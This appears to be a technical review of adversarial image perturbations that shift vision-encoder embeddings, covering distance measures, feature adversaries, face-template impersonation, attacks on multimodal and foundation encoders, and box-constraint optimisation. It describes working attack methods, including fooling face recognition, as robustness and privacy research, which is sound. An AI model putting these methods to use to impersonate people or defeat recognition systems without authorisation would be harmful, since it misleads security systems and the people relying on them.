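# Total-variation and box constraints on adversarial image perturbations that shift an embedding

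## Images, embeddings and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that shifts a neural network's output far more than it alters the picture. When the network is an encoder, its output is an embedding, a vector (ordered list of numbers) that represents the image when software searches, matches or sorts pictures. A perturbation can move the embedding of a dog photograph next to that of a car while the photograph still looks like a dog. Robustness researchers compute such perturbations to test encoders, and some privacy tools compute them so that software no longer matches a face photograph to the person it shows.

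An unconstrained perturbation that shifts an image's embedding tends to leave visible changes. A box constraint limits these changes by capping how much each pixel can change. Total variation, a sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, can serve as a penalty on roughness. Both also restrict how the perturbation can shift the embedding.

### Images and encoders

A digital image is an array of pixels, and each pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. Most files store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software often divides by 255 to rescale the values to between 0 and 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that 8-bit files discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range.

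Encoders usually shrink an image before processing it, commonly to 224 × 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Twelve of the thirteen encoders in *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), a study of retrieval among near-identical objects, take images of that size. Some current encoders take larger images. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) uses Meta's Perception Encoder, which turns a 336 × 336 image into 1,024 numbers, and a version of Google's SigLIP 2 that turns a 384 × 384 image into 1,152.

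The individual numbers in an embedding seldom mean anything on their own. The useful information is in which images are close together, and training determines this. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on 400 million images with their captions. One encoder embeds images and the other embeds text in the same space. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The embedding of a sentence can therefore serve as a target for an image.

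### Comparing two embeddings

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. For the two-dimensional embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For the same two embeddings, it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

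Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can disagree. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) lie 5 apart, yet their cosine similarity is 1 because one is twice the other. Many systems avoid this by scaling every embedding to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors equals 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so both measures rank images identically. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a squared distance of 0.08, which is 2 − 2 × 0.96.

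The face-recognition encoder in Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin's *FaceNet* (2015) maps each face to a unit vector of 128 numbers. It compares faces by squared distance, which ranges from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. In one illustration, a threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.45, separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs. *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026) ranks unit-length SigLIP 2 embeddings by cosine similarity but ranks unnormalised DINO embeddings by Euclidean distance. Interpreting a displacement of 0.5 therefore requires knowing the encoder and the measure.

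### The size of a perturbation

Write x for the source image and δ for the perturbation, so that the altered image is x + δ. Researchers mostly state the size of δ with one of two norms:

- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ: square every entry, add them up and take the root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. A limit on it is the perturbation budget, ε.

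If δ raises all 150,528 values by 1/255, its L-infinity norm is about 0.004 and its L2 norm is about 1.52. If δ instead changes just two values from 0 to 1, its L2 norm is similar, at about 1.41, but its L-infinity norm is 1, which is 255 times as large as in the first case.

The L2 and L-infinity norms do not depend on where in the image the changes are. A checkerboard that alternates +ε and −ε has the same norms as a uniform brightening by ε. When ε is large enough to see, the checkerboard looks like grain and the brightening looks like a slightly longer exposure. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) treat the choice of norm as a model of human sensitivity to image changes, and call finding a faithful one a project in its own right.

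### The first adversarial examples

The modern literature begins with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) and their paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked with classifiers, networks that assign an image a label, and asked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and every pixel of x + δ in [0, 1].

The last condition is the valid-range box, so a box constraint has been part of the problem from the start. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, Szegedy and colleagues minimised c|δ| plus the classifier's loss for label l. They used a version of L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, that respects the box. The constant c weights the size of the perturbation, and they searched for a value that gave a small change and the wrong label.

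They succeeded on every image they tried. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale (a root-mean-square change per pixel), or less than two 8-bit steps. In the examples they displayed, AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich. On small images of handwritten digits, perturbations of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

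*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still characterises an adversarial example by the very small norm of the change, and credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing such examples. Replacing the label loss with a distance between embeddings turns the search for adversarial examples into a search for what the literature calls feature adversaries.

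### Why tiny changes add up

The search uses the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of a quantity to be reduced, such as the distance between the embedding of x + δ and the embedding of a guide image. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the distance changes as that value rises. Slightly lowering values with positive entries or raising those with negative entries brings the embedding closer to the guide's. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass.

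The best small step depends on which norm is limited. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient under an L2 limit, but uses only the signs of the gradient's entries under an L-infinity limit. For example, if the quantity to increase has gradient (0.2, −0.1, 0.05, −0.3) over four pixels, moving each pixel by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the quantity by 0.0065. A step of the same L2 length in proportion to the gradient raises it by about 0.0075, but moves the last pixel by 0.016. The sign-only step is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient entry by the maximum allowed, however little that pixel contributes.

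Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the standard account of why such steps are so effective. If one number in the output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then a perturbation of ε per pixel whose signs all match the weights changes the sum by εmn. With ε = 1/255 and n = 150,528, that is about 590m. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical change is then about 1.5m, smaller by a factor of √n, or 388.

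Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected that account. A neuron with n inputs starts training with weights that scale roughly as 1/√n, so the perturbation's total effect grows with √n rather than n. Going from 224 × 224 to 336 × 336 pixels would then multiply the effect by 1.5. They proved this for the loss of a wide class of classifiers at initialisation. In their experiments the dependence persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it. The one-neuron argument should apply equally to one number of an embedding.

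*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also challenged the linear picture, more directly, by testing whether a network behaves linearly between an image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart. The two images lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the adversarial direction crossed more bends than a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that the first-order term accounts for most of the damage in practice. Both findings can hold because a function can bend many times along a path and still climb at roughly its initial slope. The dispute matters less for methods that recompute the gradient after each small step.

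Depth adds to the effect of width. To bound how far a perturbation can move a layer's output, Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the maximum amplification factors of the individual layers. For AlexNet's eight main layers, these factors range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is close to 800,000, excluding normalisation layers. Because the product is only an upper bound, a large value does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out.

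### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing the gradient requires the encoder's weights, which the attacker has in the white-box setting. The term "black-box" is used in different ways. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use it for an attacker who can observe only a model's outputs, whereas Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, use it for perturbations made without knowledge of the model, with some limited exceptions. In a transfer setting, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and relies on it to work on another. A privacy tool is usually in this position, because its user cannot inspect the face-recognition system that will process the photograph.

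Adversarial perturbations usually have to be larger to transfer to another network, which also makes them easier to see. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of identical design on separate halves of a digit dataset. Perturbations of about 0.06 made for the first network caused a 5.9% error rate on the second. Scaling them up to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of the same size.

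A targeted attack on a classifier tries to produce a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. For embeddings, a targeted perturbation moves the source image's embedding towards a chosen point, such as the embedding of a guide image or a sentence, and an untargeted perturbation moves it away from its original position. Untargeted perturbations are less constrained because they can move the embedding in any direction.

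### Visible artifacts

Hardly anyone would notice a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most one 8-bit step. When the limit is eight steps, people can often see the change, and the visible traces take a few recognisable forms.

Grain appears when the values of neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions. In a patch of clear sky where every value is 200, a sign step of 8 leaves some pixels at 192 and others at 208, so neighbours that matched can now differ by 16. Foliage or gravel would hide a difference of that size, but it shows in sky and smooth skin because they have no texture.

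Colour speckle arises because a pixel's red, green and blue values each have their own gradient. A grey pixel at (128, 128, 128) may become faintly magenta at (136, 120, 136), beside a faintly green neighbour at (120, 136, 120).

Clipping can erase highlight detail at the top of the range. If a bright cloud has values of 250, 252 and 254, adding 8 to each produces 258, 260 and 262, which exceed the 8-bit maximum of 255. Clipping sets all three to 255, so the shading disappears. Subtraction can erase shadow detail near 0 in the same way.

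Wiyatno and colleagues distinguish imperceptible perturbations from inconspicuous ones, which a viewer may notice but not find suspicious. Light grain might pass as sensor noise in a night photograph but look wrong in a studio portrait, so whether a perturbation is inconspicuous depends on the picture as well as the perturbation budget.

An attacker may be able to remove these artifacts without giving up much embedding displacement. The Perception Encoder maps 338,688 pixel values to 1,024 numbers, so to first order at least 337,664 independent directions of pixel change leave the embedding unchanged. Many perturbations therefore produce the same small shift, and some may be much smoother than others. However, the smoother ones are often larger, in which case they produce less displacement under a fixed limit on perturbation size.

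*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) suggests how much larger a perturbation might need to be when it must be smooth. The paper compares the smallest perturbation that changes a label with the smallest one that does so inside a random subspace, meaning m randomly chosen directions out of d. If the boundary between labels curves little, the restricted perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as large, so keeping 1% of the directions makes it about 10 times as large. Smooth perturbations are not a random subspace, however, and an encoder may be more or less sensitive to them than to the average direction. The actual increase has to be measured in experiments on particular encoders.

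## Objectives that match or displace an embedding

An attack on an encoder needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the perturbed image still is from the intended result. Write φ(x) for the embedding of an image x, g for a guide image, and t for a target embedding of any kind. Most published attacks on encoders minimise some version of one of these:

- ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖², the squared Euclidean distance to the guide image's embedding
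- 1 − cos(φ(x + δ), t), which falls as the cosine similarity to the target rises
- cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x)), the similarity to the source image's own embedding, with no target at all

The Euclidean loss is zero only when the two embeddings are identical, while the cosine loss is zero whenever they point in the same direction. The choice hardly matters for encoders that scale every embedding to length 1.

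Minimising similarity to the source rewards any move away from the original embedding. At δ = 0, however, the similarity is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero. A small random change or a rounding error has to move δ away from zero first.

### Matching an embedding and flipping a label

A classifier's last step usually turns an embedding into one score per class and picks the highest, so a whole region of embeddings shares each label. An attack that only aims to change the label can stop as soon as the embedding enters the right region, and may leave most of the embedding unchanged. The 2019 conference paper *FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* raised this point about the attacks of its time, most of which optimised the classifier's output and left it unclear what happened to the representations inside the network.

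Matching the guide's embedding is a stricter goal. If φ(x + δ) equals φ(g) exactly, any output computed from the embedding alone, such as a label, search result or caption, is the same as it would be for the guide. The attacker doesn't need to know what the embedding is used for. An approximate match doesn't guarantee the same output, and how close it needs to be depends on the task.

### Feature adversaries on CaffeNet

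The Euclidean loss entered this literature with Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, who named the resulting images feature adversaries. They took φ to be the output of a chosen layer of an ordinary classifier and solved:

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε.

Wiyatno and colleagues describe this as a modified version of the original L-BFGS attack. It drops the label loss and replaces the penalty on the perturbation's overall size with a cap on each pixel. The solver was L-BFGS-B, a variant of L-BFGS that accepts such a cap directly.

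For most images and networks, Sabour and colleagues used a fixed ε of 10 out of 255, and raised it only for layers close to the input. They judged the distortion at that setting to be negligible by inspecting the images. They conceded that the L-infinity norm is not the best model of what people can see, but preferred it to L2.

They tested mainly on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and mainly targeted FC7, a late layer that outputs 4,096 numbers. They drew 100 random source-guide pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and matched each source to its guide at FC7. CaffeNet never gave an altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases, although the loss doesn't use labels. Other networks, including GoogLeNet and versions of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

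The effect carried over only partly to networks that the optimiser had not used. On average, these networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class.

Sabour and colleagues measured how close the embeddings came for over 20,000 pairs of source and guide images. For each pair, they divided the distance between the adversarial and guide embeddings by the distance between the source and guide embeddings. This ratio is 1 before the attack and 0 for a perfect match. With ε = 5, it fell below 0.8 in 99.9% of pairs. With ε = 10, only 8% of adversarial embeddings were closer to the source's embedding than the embeddings of two images from the source's class typically are to each other. However, the pairs vary mostly in their guides, since the dataset used just 20 source images.

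The supplement to the paper gives the mean ratio for a range of budgets and three layers:

| Layer matched | Numbers in layer | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 | ε = 20 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (early) | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm2 (early) | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7 (late) | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

At FC7, a budget of 5 levels removed 68% of the distance to the guide. Raising the budget to 10 removed another 20%, and raising it from 10 to 25 removed only 7% more. At the early layers, a budget of 20 removed only half the distance.

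Dimension may be part of the explanation. Conv2 outputs more values than the 154,587 pixel values in CaffeNet's input, so changing the pixels cannot produce every possible Conv2 output. But Norm2 has less than a quarter as many values as Conv2 and gave the same ratios. The optimiser also came closer to the guide on Conv3, which has 64,896 values, than on the smaller Norm2. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the relation between dimension and distance is not straightforward.

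With random orthonormal weights in place of its learned ones, CaffeNet again had a ratio of 0.12 at FC7 with ε = 10. This suggests that the architecture is at least part of the cause.

They also tested whether linearity could account for the result by replacing the network with its first-order approximation around the source image and finding the best perturbation under the same cap. This moved the embedding no more than about 20% of the way to the guide's. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term closely approximates the damage to a classifier's loss, but reaching a distant embedding takes many steps, with the gradient recomputed at each.

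The same paper compares feature adversaries with label attacks. Many units in CaffeNet output zero for a given image, so the paper measures how many are active for both the source and its altered copy, as a share of those active for either. At the fifth convolutional layer, this share was 70% for a label attack and 33% for a feature adversary. At FC7, the figures were 39% and 12%. Feature adversaries also resembled natural images statistically, in that their embeddings, unlike those of label adversaries, fitted in among those of the guide's neighbours.

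On low-resolution images and handwritten characters, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the cap until traces of the guide became visible. On a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, matching FC7 often stalled, but matching the class scores one layer later worked easily. They suspected that fine-tuning had distorted FC7 so that Euclidean distance there was no longer very meaningful.

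### Measures of displacement

If the distance ratio is below 0.5, the triangle inequality guarantees that the adversarial embedding is nearer to the guide than to the source. Above 0.5, it may be nearer to either. Untargeted perturbations have no guide, so researchers report the distance or similarity to the source instead.

Cosine gain is the cosine similarity to the target after the attack minus the similarity before it, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 is a gain of 0.5. Whether that is large depends on the similarity between genuine matches in the same embedding space, which can be surprisingly low between images and text.

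Nearest-neighbour overlap is a unit-free measure of how closely an adversarial embedding matches its guide. Sabour and colleagues listed the three dataset images closest to each adversarial embedding and the three closest to its guide. For CaffeNet at ε = 10, the two lists were identical for 71% of 100 pairs and shared at least two images for 95%. For GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%.

Downstream success is the share of images for which a system built on the encoder gives the intended result, such as a chosen label or a failed face match. This measure comes closest to what an attacker or a privacy tool's user cares about, but it covers only the systems tested.

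These measures can disagree. Suppose a face-recognition system stores one embedding for Anna at (0, 0) and one for Ben at (10, 0). A perturbation moves the embedding of one photograph of Anna 4 units, from (1, 0) to (1, 4), but the nearest stored embedding is still Anna's, 4.1 units away, while Ben's is 9.8 units away. Another perturbation moves the embedding of a second photograph of Anna only 1 unit, from (4.5, 0) to (5.5, 0), and the photograph now matches Ben.

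Whether a perturbation prevents a match also depends on the system's decision rule. A system that accepts a match only within a distance of 3 would reject the first photograph after its perturbation, while one that always returns the nearest person would still identify the person as Anna. For a privacy tool, a large average displacement is therefore weak evidence of protection unless the test also includes other people's embeddings and a realistic threshold.

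### From face templates to text targets

In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) applied the Euclidean loss to face recognition. Their target could be any vector, not just the embedding of a single photograph. They averaged the embeddings of up to 50 images of a person into a template, then perturbed other people's photographs so that their embeddings moved towards it.

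LOTS also replaced L-BFGS, which is computationally intensive, with a simple loop. Each pass computes the gradient of half the squared distance, divides it by its largest entry so that no pixel value moves by more than one 8-bit level, takes the step and clips the result to the valid range. The algorithm keeps fractional pixel values between steps but tests a rounded copy, and it stops once that copy is close enough to the template. LOTS fixes the displacement and lets the perturbation grow as large as needed within a limit of 500 steps, whereas Sabour and colleagues fixed the perturbation budget and measured the displacement.

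The experiment used VGG Face, a network trained on 2,622 people. Rozsa and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at a Euclidean distance of 630.46 or a cosine similarity of about 0.85, so that one impostor comparison in a thousand would pass. They altered each of twelve source faces, six of them from outside the dataset, to imitate every other person in it. All attempts succeeded against the systems that compared embeddings, and about 98% succeeded against the complete classifier. The perturbations used against the embedding systems were also slightly less perceptible by the paper's similarity score.

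Rozsa and colleagues concluded that systems built on embeddings are easier to attack. That holds for their thresholds, but the two kinds of system set different tests. An embedding only has to come within a fixed distance of one template, while the classifier's score for the target has to beat 2,621 others. They expected that attacks could still meet stricter thresholds, but left open whether the perturbations would still be hard to see.

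In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used nearly the same loss to test what embeddings record. They took two unrelated photographs and altered one to minimise the distance between their embeddings, at first with no limit on δ. With a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the altered photograph ended up with almost the same embedding as the other while still looking nearly identical to its own original. They argued that such pairs should not exist if embeddings recorded the high-level content of pictures. With robustly trained encoders, the embedding came close to the target only after much larger changes to the photograph.

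When Engstrom and colleagues did limit the L2 norm of δ, they reported the remaining distance divided by the length of the target's embedding. This measure is not interchangeable with Sabour and colleagues' ratio. For example, if the source embedding is (3, 4) and the target embedding is (6, 8), the distance between them is 5 and the target's length is 10. Before any attack, Engstrom and colleagues' measure is therefore 0.5, while Sabour and colleagues' ratio is 1.

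Encoders that place several kinds of data in one space allow targets other than images. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which embed images, text and sound together. They chose the cosine loss because different kinds of input can have embeddings of different lengths. They minimised it with 7,500 steps of projected gradient descent, perturbing each of 100 ImageNet photographs to match a sentence of the form "A photo of a ..." that named a randomly chosen, unrelated class.

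Real photographs and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 in ImageBind. The random pairs started at 0.09. The attack raised this as follows:

| Budget ε (out of 255) | Mean cosine similarity to target | Classified as target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 100% |
| 16 | 0.96 | 100% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 100% |

At a budget of 1, meaning each pixel value could change by at most one 8-bit level, the altered photographs were about twice as similar to a false label as ordinary photographs are to their true ones. The success rate for classification, which means choosing the label with the nearest embedding, reached its maximum at a budget of 4, while similarity kept rising. AudioCLIP showed much the same pattern with lower similarities, which were 0.36 at a budget of 1 and 0.78 at 16.

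Other tasks required a closer match to the target embedding. In a version of the attack that could only query ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues stopped once the label changed, at a similarity of 0.26. This fooled the classifier 98% of the time, but when a generative model made images from the same embeddings, almost none showed the target. Raising the similarity to 0.37 increased the share that did to 38%. The attack fools the classifier as long as the target is the nearest label on its list, but the generator uses the whole vector.

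Displacement was also fragile in ways that a similarity score on the attacked encoder does not measure. At a budget of 16, perturbations made for ImageBind always fooled a CLIP encoder of the same architecture but never fooled AudioCLIP. JPEG compression cut the success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP, although optimising the perturbations to survive compression recovered most of the loss. Displacement measured before an image is saved may therefore poorly predict displacement in the uploaded file.

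### Attacks on foundation-model encoders

A vision foundation model is a large encoder that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested the untargeted loss on such models, including several sizes of DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. They ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 8 out of 255, and compared attacks at a fixed average distortion, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels per pixel value.

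*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* subtracts the average embedding of a set of training images before computing the cosine similarity in its loss. Some encoders produce embeddings that all share a large common component, which makes any two of them look similar, so an uncentred cosine can hide a displacement that matters a great deal to the task. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1.

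The attack's effect also depends on which vector is treated as the embedding. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and outputs one vector for each patch, plus a "class token" that summarises the image. On the smallest DINOv2 model, displacing the class token cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 7.9%, and displacing the patch vectors cut it to 0.1%. The score for segmentation, which marks the outline of each object, fell from 81.4 to 19.2 when the class token was displaced and to 11.6 when the patch vectors were. An attack designed only for segmentation lowered that score slightly further, to 9.2, but left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

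The attack also degraded image retrieval and question answering. On the easy version of a building-retrieval test, the smallest DINOv2 model's mean average precision fell from 82.1 to 0.6, and the largest model's from 85.2 to 7.4. Pulfer and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of small models to their shorter embeddings, but this explanation fits poorly with the CaffeNet results on dimension. With PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, the attack lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on open-ended questions. Yes/no questions can be answered correctly by chance, so accuracy on them falls less for the same displacement of the embedding.

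The most recent of these attacks returns to guide images. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, trained a second network to produce a separate perturbation for each source image, all aimed at the embedding of one guide, which they call the threat image. The training loss is

2‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖ + ‖δ‖,

and a clipping step enforces the budget. The second term keeps the perturbation small, so the weight of 2 sets the exchange rate between displacement and visible change. At a weight of 5 the changes became noticeable. Without the second term the images looked plainly different from their sources, while the success rate, already 98% to 100% at a weight of 2, had almost no room to improve.

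Lei and colleagues call this the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders. Zhang and colleagues had already aimed at arbitrary targets without knowing the downstream task, so the trained generator is more novel than the targeting. Across ten small encoders and three image collections, the average share of images that were assigned the guide's class ranged from 61% to 100%. Against CLIP, it ranged from 68% to 100%.

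The attack's measured success could vary greatly with the downstream test. In the hardest setting, where the attacker trained on one collection and the system ran on another, only 27% of altered images were assigned the guide's class with the MoCo v2+ encoder. In a retrieval test of the top ten results, the success rate for the same encoder and collections was 99.9%. For another encoder, W-MSE, success was higher in classification (54%) than in retrieval (34%).

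Lei and colleagues also compared losses on the CIFAR-10 image collection. Euclidean distance succeeded almost every time, while cosine distance had a success rate of 100% on three of six encoders and 0% to 11% on the rest. They suggest that cosine distance fails because it ignores the length of the embedding, but that cannot fully explain the failures, since it worked well for Zhang and colleagues. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, whereas Euclidean distance is unbounded, so with an unchanged weight the term that keeps δ small may have dominated the training.

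The two papers differ on whether fine-tuning the encoder for a new task undoes the attack. Pulfer and colleagues found that fine-tuning every weight largely does. Under perturbations made for the original DINOv2, accuracy rose from 0.2% without fine-tuning to 92.4% with it. When they trained only small added matrices, accuracy was 10.4%. Lei and colleagues' attack still had average success rates of 84% to 100% on fine-tuned encoders. They explain that fine-tuning barely changed the weights in their experiment, which would mean the perturbations still targeted almost the same encoder.

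## Box constraints on pixel values

A box constraint gives each pixel value its own lower and upper bound. Attacks on embeddings usually limit the change in each value to a few levels out of 255, and a gradient step alone does not enforce that limit. The allowed region is a rectangle for two pixel values and a box for three, and the same name is used in higher dimensions, such as the 150,528 values of a 224×224 RGB image.

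### The valid range and the budget

Researchers use two box constraints. The valid-range box keeps every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1 and is the same for every image. The budget box keeps every pixel within ε of its value in the source image, so it is centred on that image.

Neither box is enough alone. Under the valid range alone, δ = g − x turns the source into the guide image and matches its embedding perfectly, which is why Szegedy and colleagues also had to penalise the size of the perturbation. Under the budget alone, a pixel at 250 may rise to 258, which an 8-bit file cannot store. Wiyatno and colleagues accordingly list both conditions when they describe the iterated form of the fast gradient sign method. Together the two boxes leave each pixel the interval

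[max(0, x − ε), min(1, x + ε)].

With a budget of 8 out of 255, a pixel at 250 can take any value from 242 to 255, and a pixel at 3 can take any value from 0 to 11. A mid-grey pixel can move 8 levels either way. A pure white pixel can only darken, so in an overexposed sky the upper limit of 255 rules out half the changes the budget would allow.

### Clipping after each step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, joined the two boxes in one formula. If X is the source value and X′ is the value after a gradient step, the new value is

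min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

The formula returns 255 if a step takes the pixel at 250 to 261, and 0 if a step takes the pixel at 3 to −2. Kurakin and colleagues applied the formula after every sign step. They moved each pixel by one level per step and ran 10 steps for a budget of 8, which is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its interval. Akhtar and Mian report that this loop is projected gradient descent under an L-infinity limit.

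*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) defines projection as moving to the nearest allowed point. For a box, clipping finds that point exactly. The squared distance between a proposed image u and an allowed image v is the sum of (uᵢ − vᵢ)² over all pixel values. Since the box bounds each vᵢ separately, each term can be minimised on its own. The nearest allowed value is uᵢ itself if uᵢ is within the bounds, and otherwise the closer bound. In the example, (261, −2) moves to (255, 0), a distance of √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3, and every other allowed pair is further away.

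An L2 limit is less convenient to combine with the box constraint. The usual method shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length and then clips the pixel values. The resulting image satisfies both limits but may not be the nearest one that does.

Exact projection onto the box does not guarantee an effective or subtle perturbation. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that a single sign step with a budget of 2 halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier, and that larger budgets reduced it little further until about 32. The iterated version obeyed the same box but caused more errors at moderate budgets and made finer changes. A single step pushes almost every pixel to the edge of its interval, which destroys the picture at large budgets. The researchers kept their later experiments to budgets of 16 or less, where they judged that people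 would see the perturbation as slight noise, if they noticed it at all.

### Bounded solvers, substitutions and penalties

Clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, raised this problem for momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past steps to each new one. Suppose a pixel is at 255 with a velocity of +5 levels per step, and momentum keeps 90% of the velocity at each step. If each new gradient contributes −1, the velocity becomes 3.5, 2.15, 0.94 and then −0.16. Clipping therefore holds the pixel at 255 for three steps, even though the gradient is already pushing it down.

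L-BFGS-B avoids this by including the bounds when it calculates each step. It works out which pixels should sit at a bound, holds them there, and uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to move the others. Szegedy and colleagues used it to enforce the valid range, while Sabour and colleagues used it to enforce the budget. Most attackers now prefer simpler optimisers such as Adam, which have no built-in bounds.

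Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of adding the valid-range box to such an optimiser:

- Projected gradient descent clips the image after each step.
- Clipped gradient descent leaves the variables free and clips inside the loss, so that the network always receives a valid image. A pixel that drifts to 1.2 then has a gradient of zero, because a small change to it doesn't alter the clipped image, and it can get stuck there.
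- A change of variables optimises an unbounded number w for each pixel value and sets that value to ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1.

They tested all three on a classifier of handwritten digits. With one of their best losses, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 norm of the perturbation was as follows:

| Target label | Projected | Clipped inside the loss | Tanh |
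|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.95 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Random | 3.41 | 4.11 | 3.47 |
| Hardest | 5.89 | 7.50 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the loss required perturbations 12% to 27% larger than the best alternative did, while projection and tanh performed almost equally well. The choice mattered more with a poorly behaved loss. When Carlini and Wagner computed the loss from the classifier's probabilities instead of its raw scores, the success rate on random targets was 74% with projection, 63% with clipping inside the loss and 44% with tanh.

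They nevertheless adopted tanh for their own L2 attack, arguing that it smooths out the flat regions where clipped gradient descent gets stuck. The gradient no longer reaches zero, but it becomes very small near the limits. The derivative of the pixel value p with respect to w is ½(1 − tanh²(w)), which equals 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 at mid-grey but 0.038 at level 250, which is 13 times smaller.

Plain gradient descent multiplies the pixel gradient by this factor twice, once to get the gradient for w and once when the change in w becomes a change in the pixel. For the same pixel gradient, a pixel at 250 therefore moves about 169 times more slowly than a mid-grey one. Adam divides each variable's gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels the first factor but leaves the second. A pure black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner adjusted the scale slightly.

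The substitution can also cover both boxes at once by setting the pixel to (l + h)/2 + ((h − l)/2) × tanh(w), where l and h are the ends of the interval in which the boxes overlap. With a budget of 8, a pixel at 250 can range from 242 to 255, so it becomes 248.5 + 6.5 × tanh(w). The slow regions then lie at the edges of the budget. To first order, the best perturbation puts every pixel at one of these edges, so a tanh attack tends to leave some of its budget unused.

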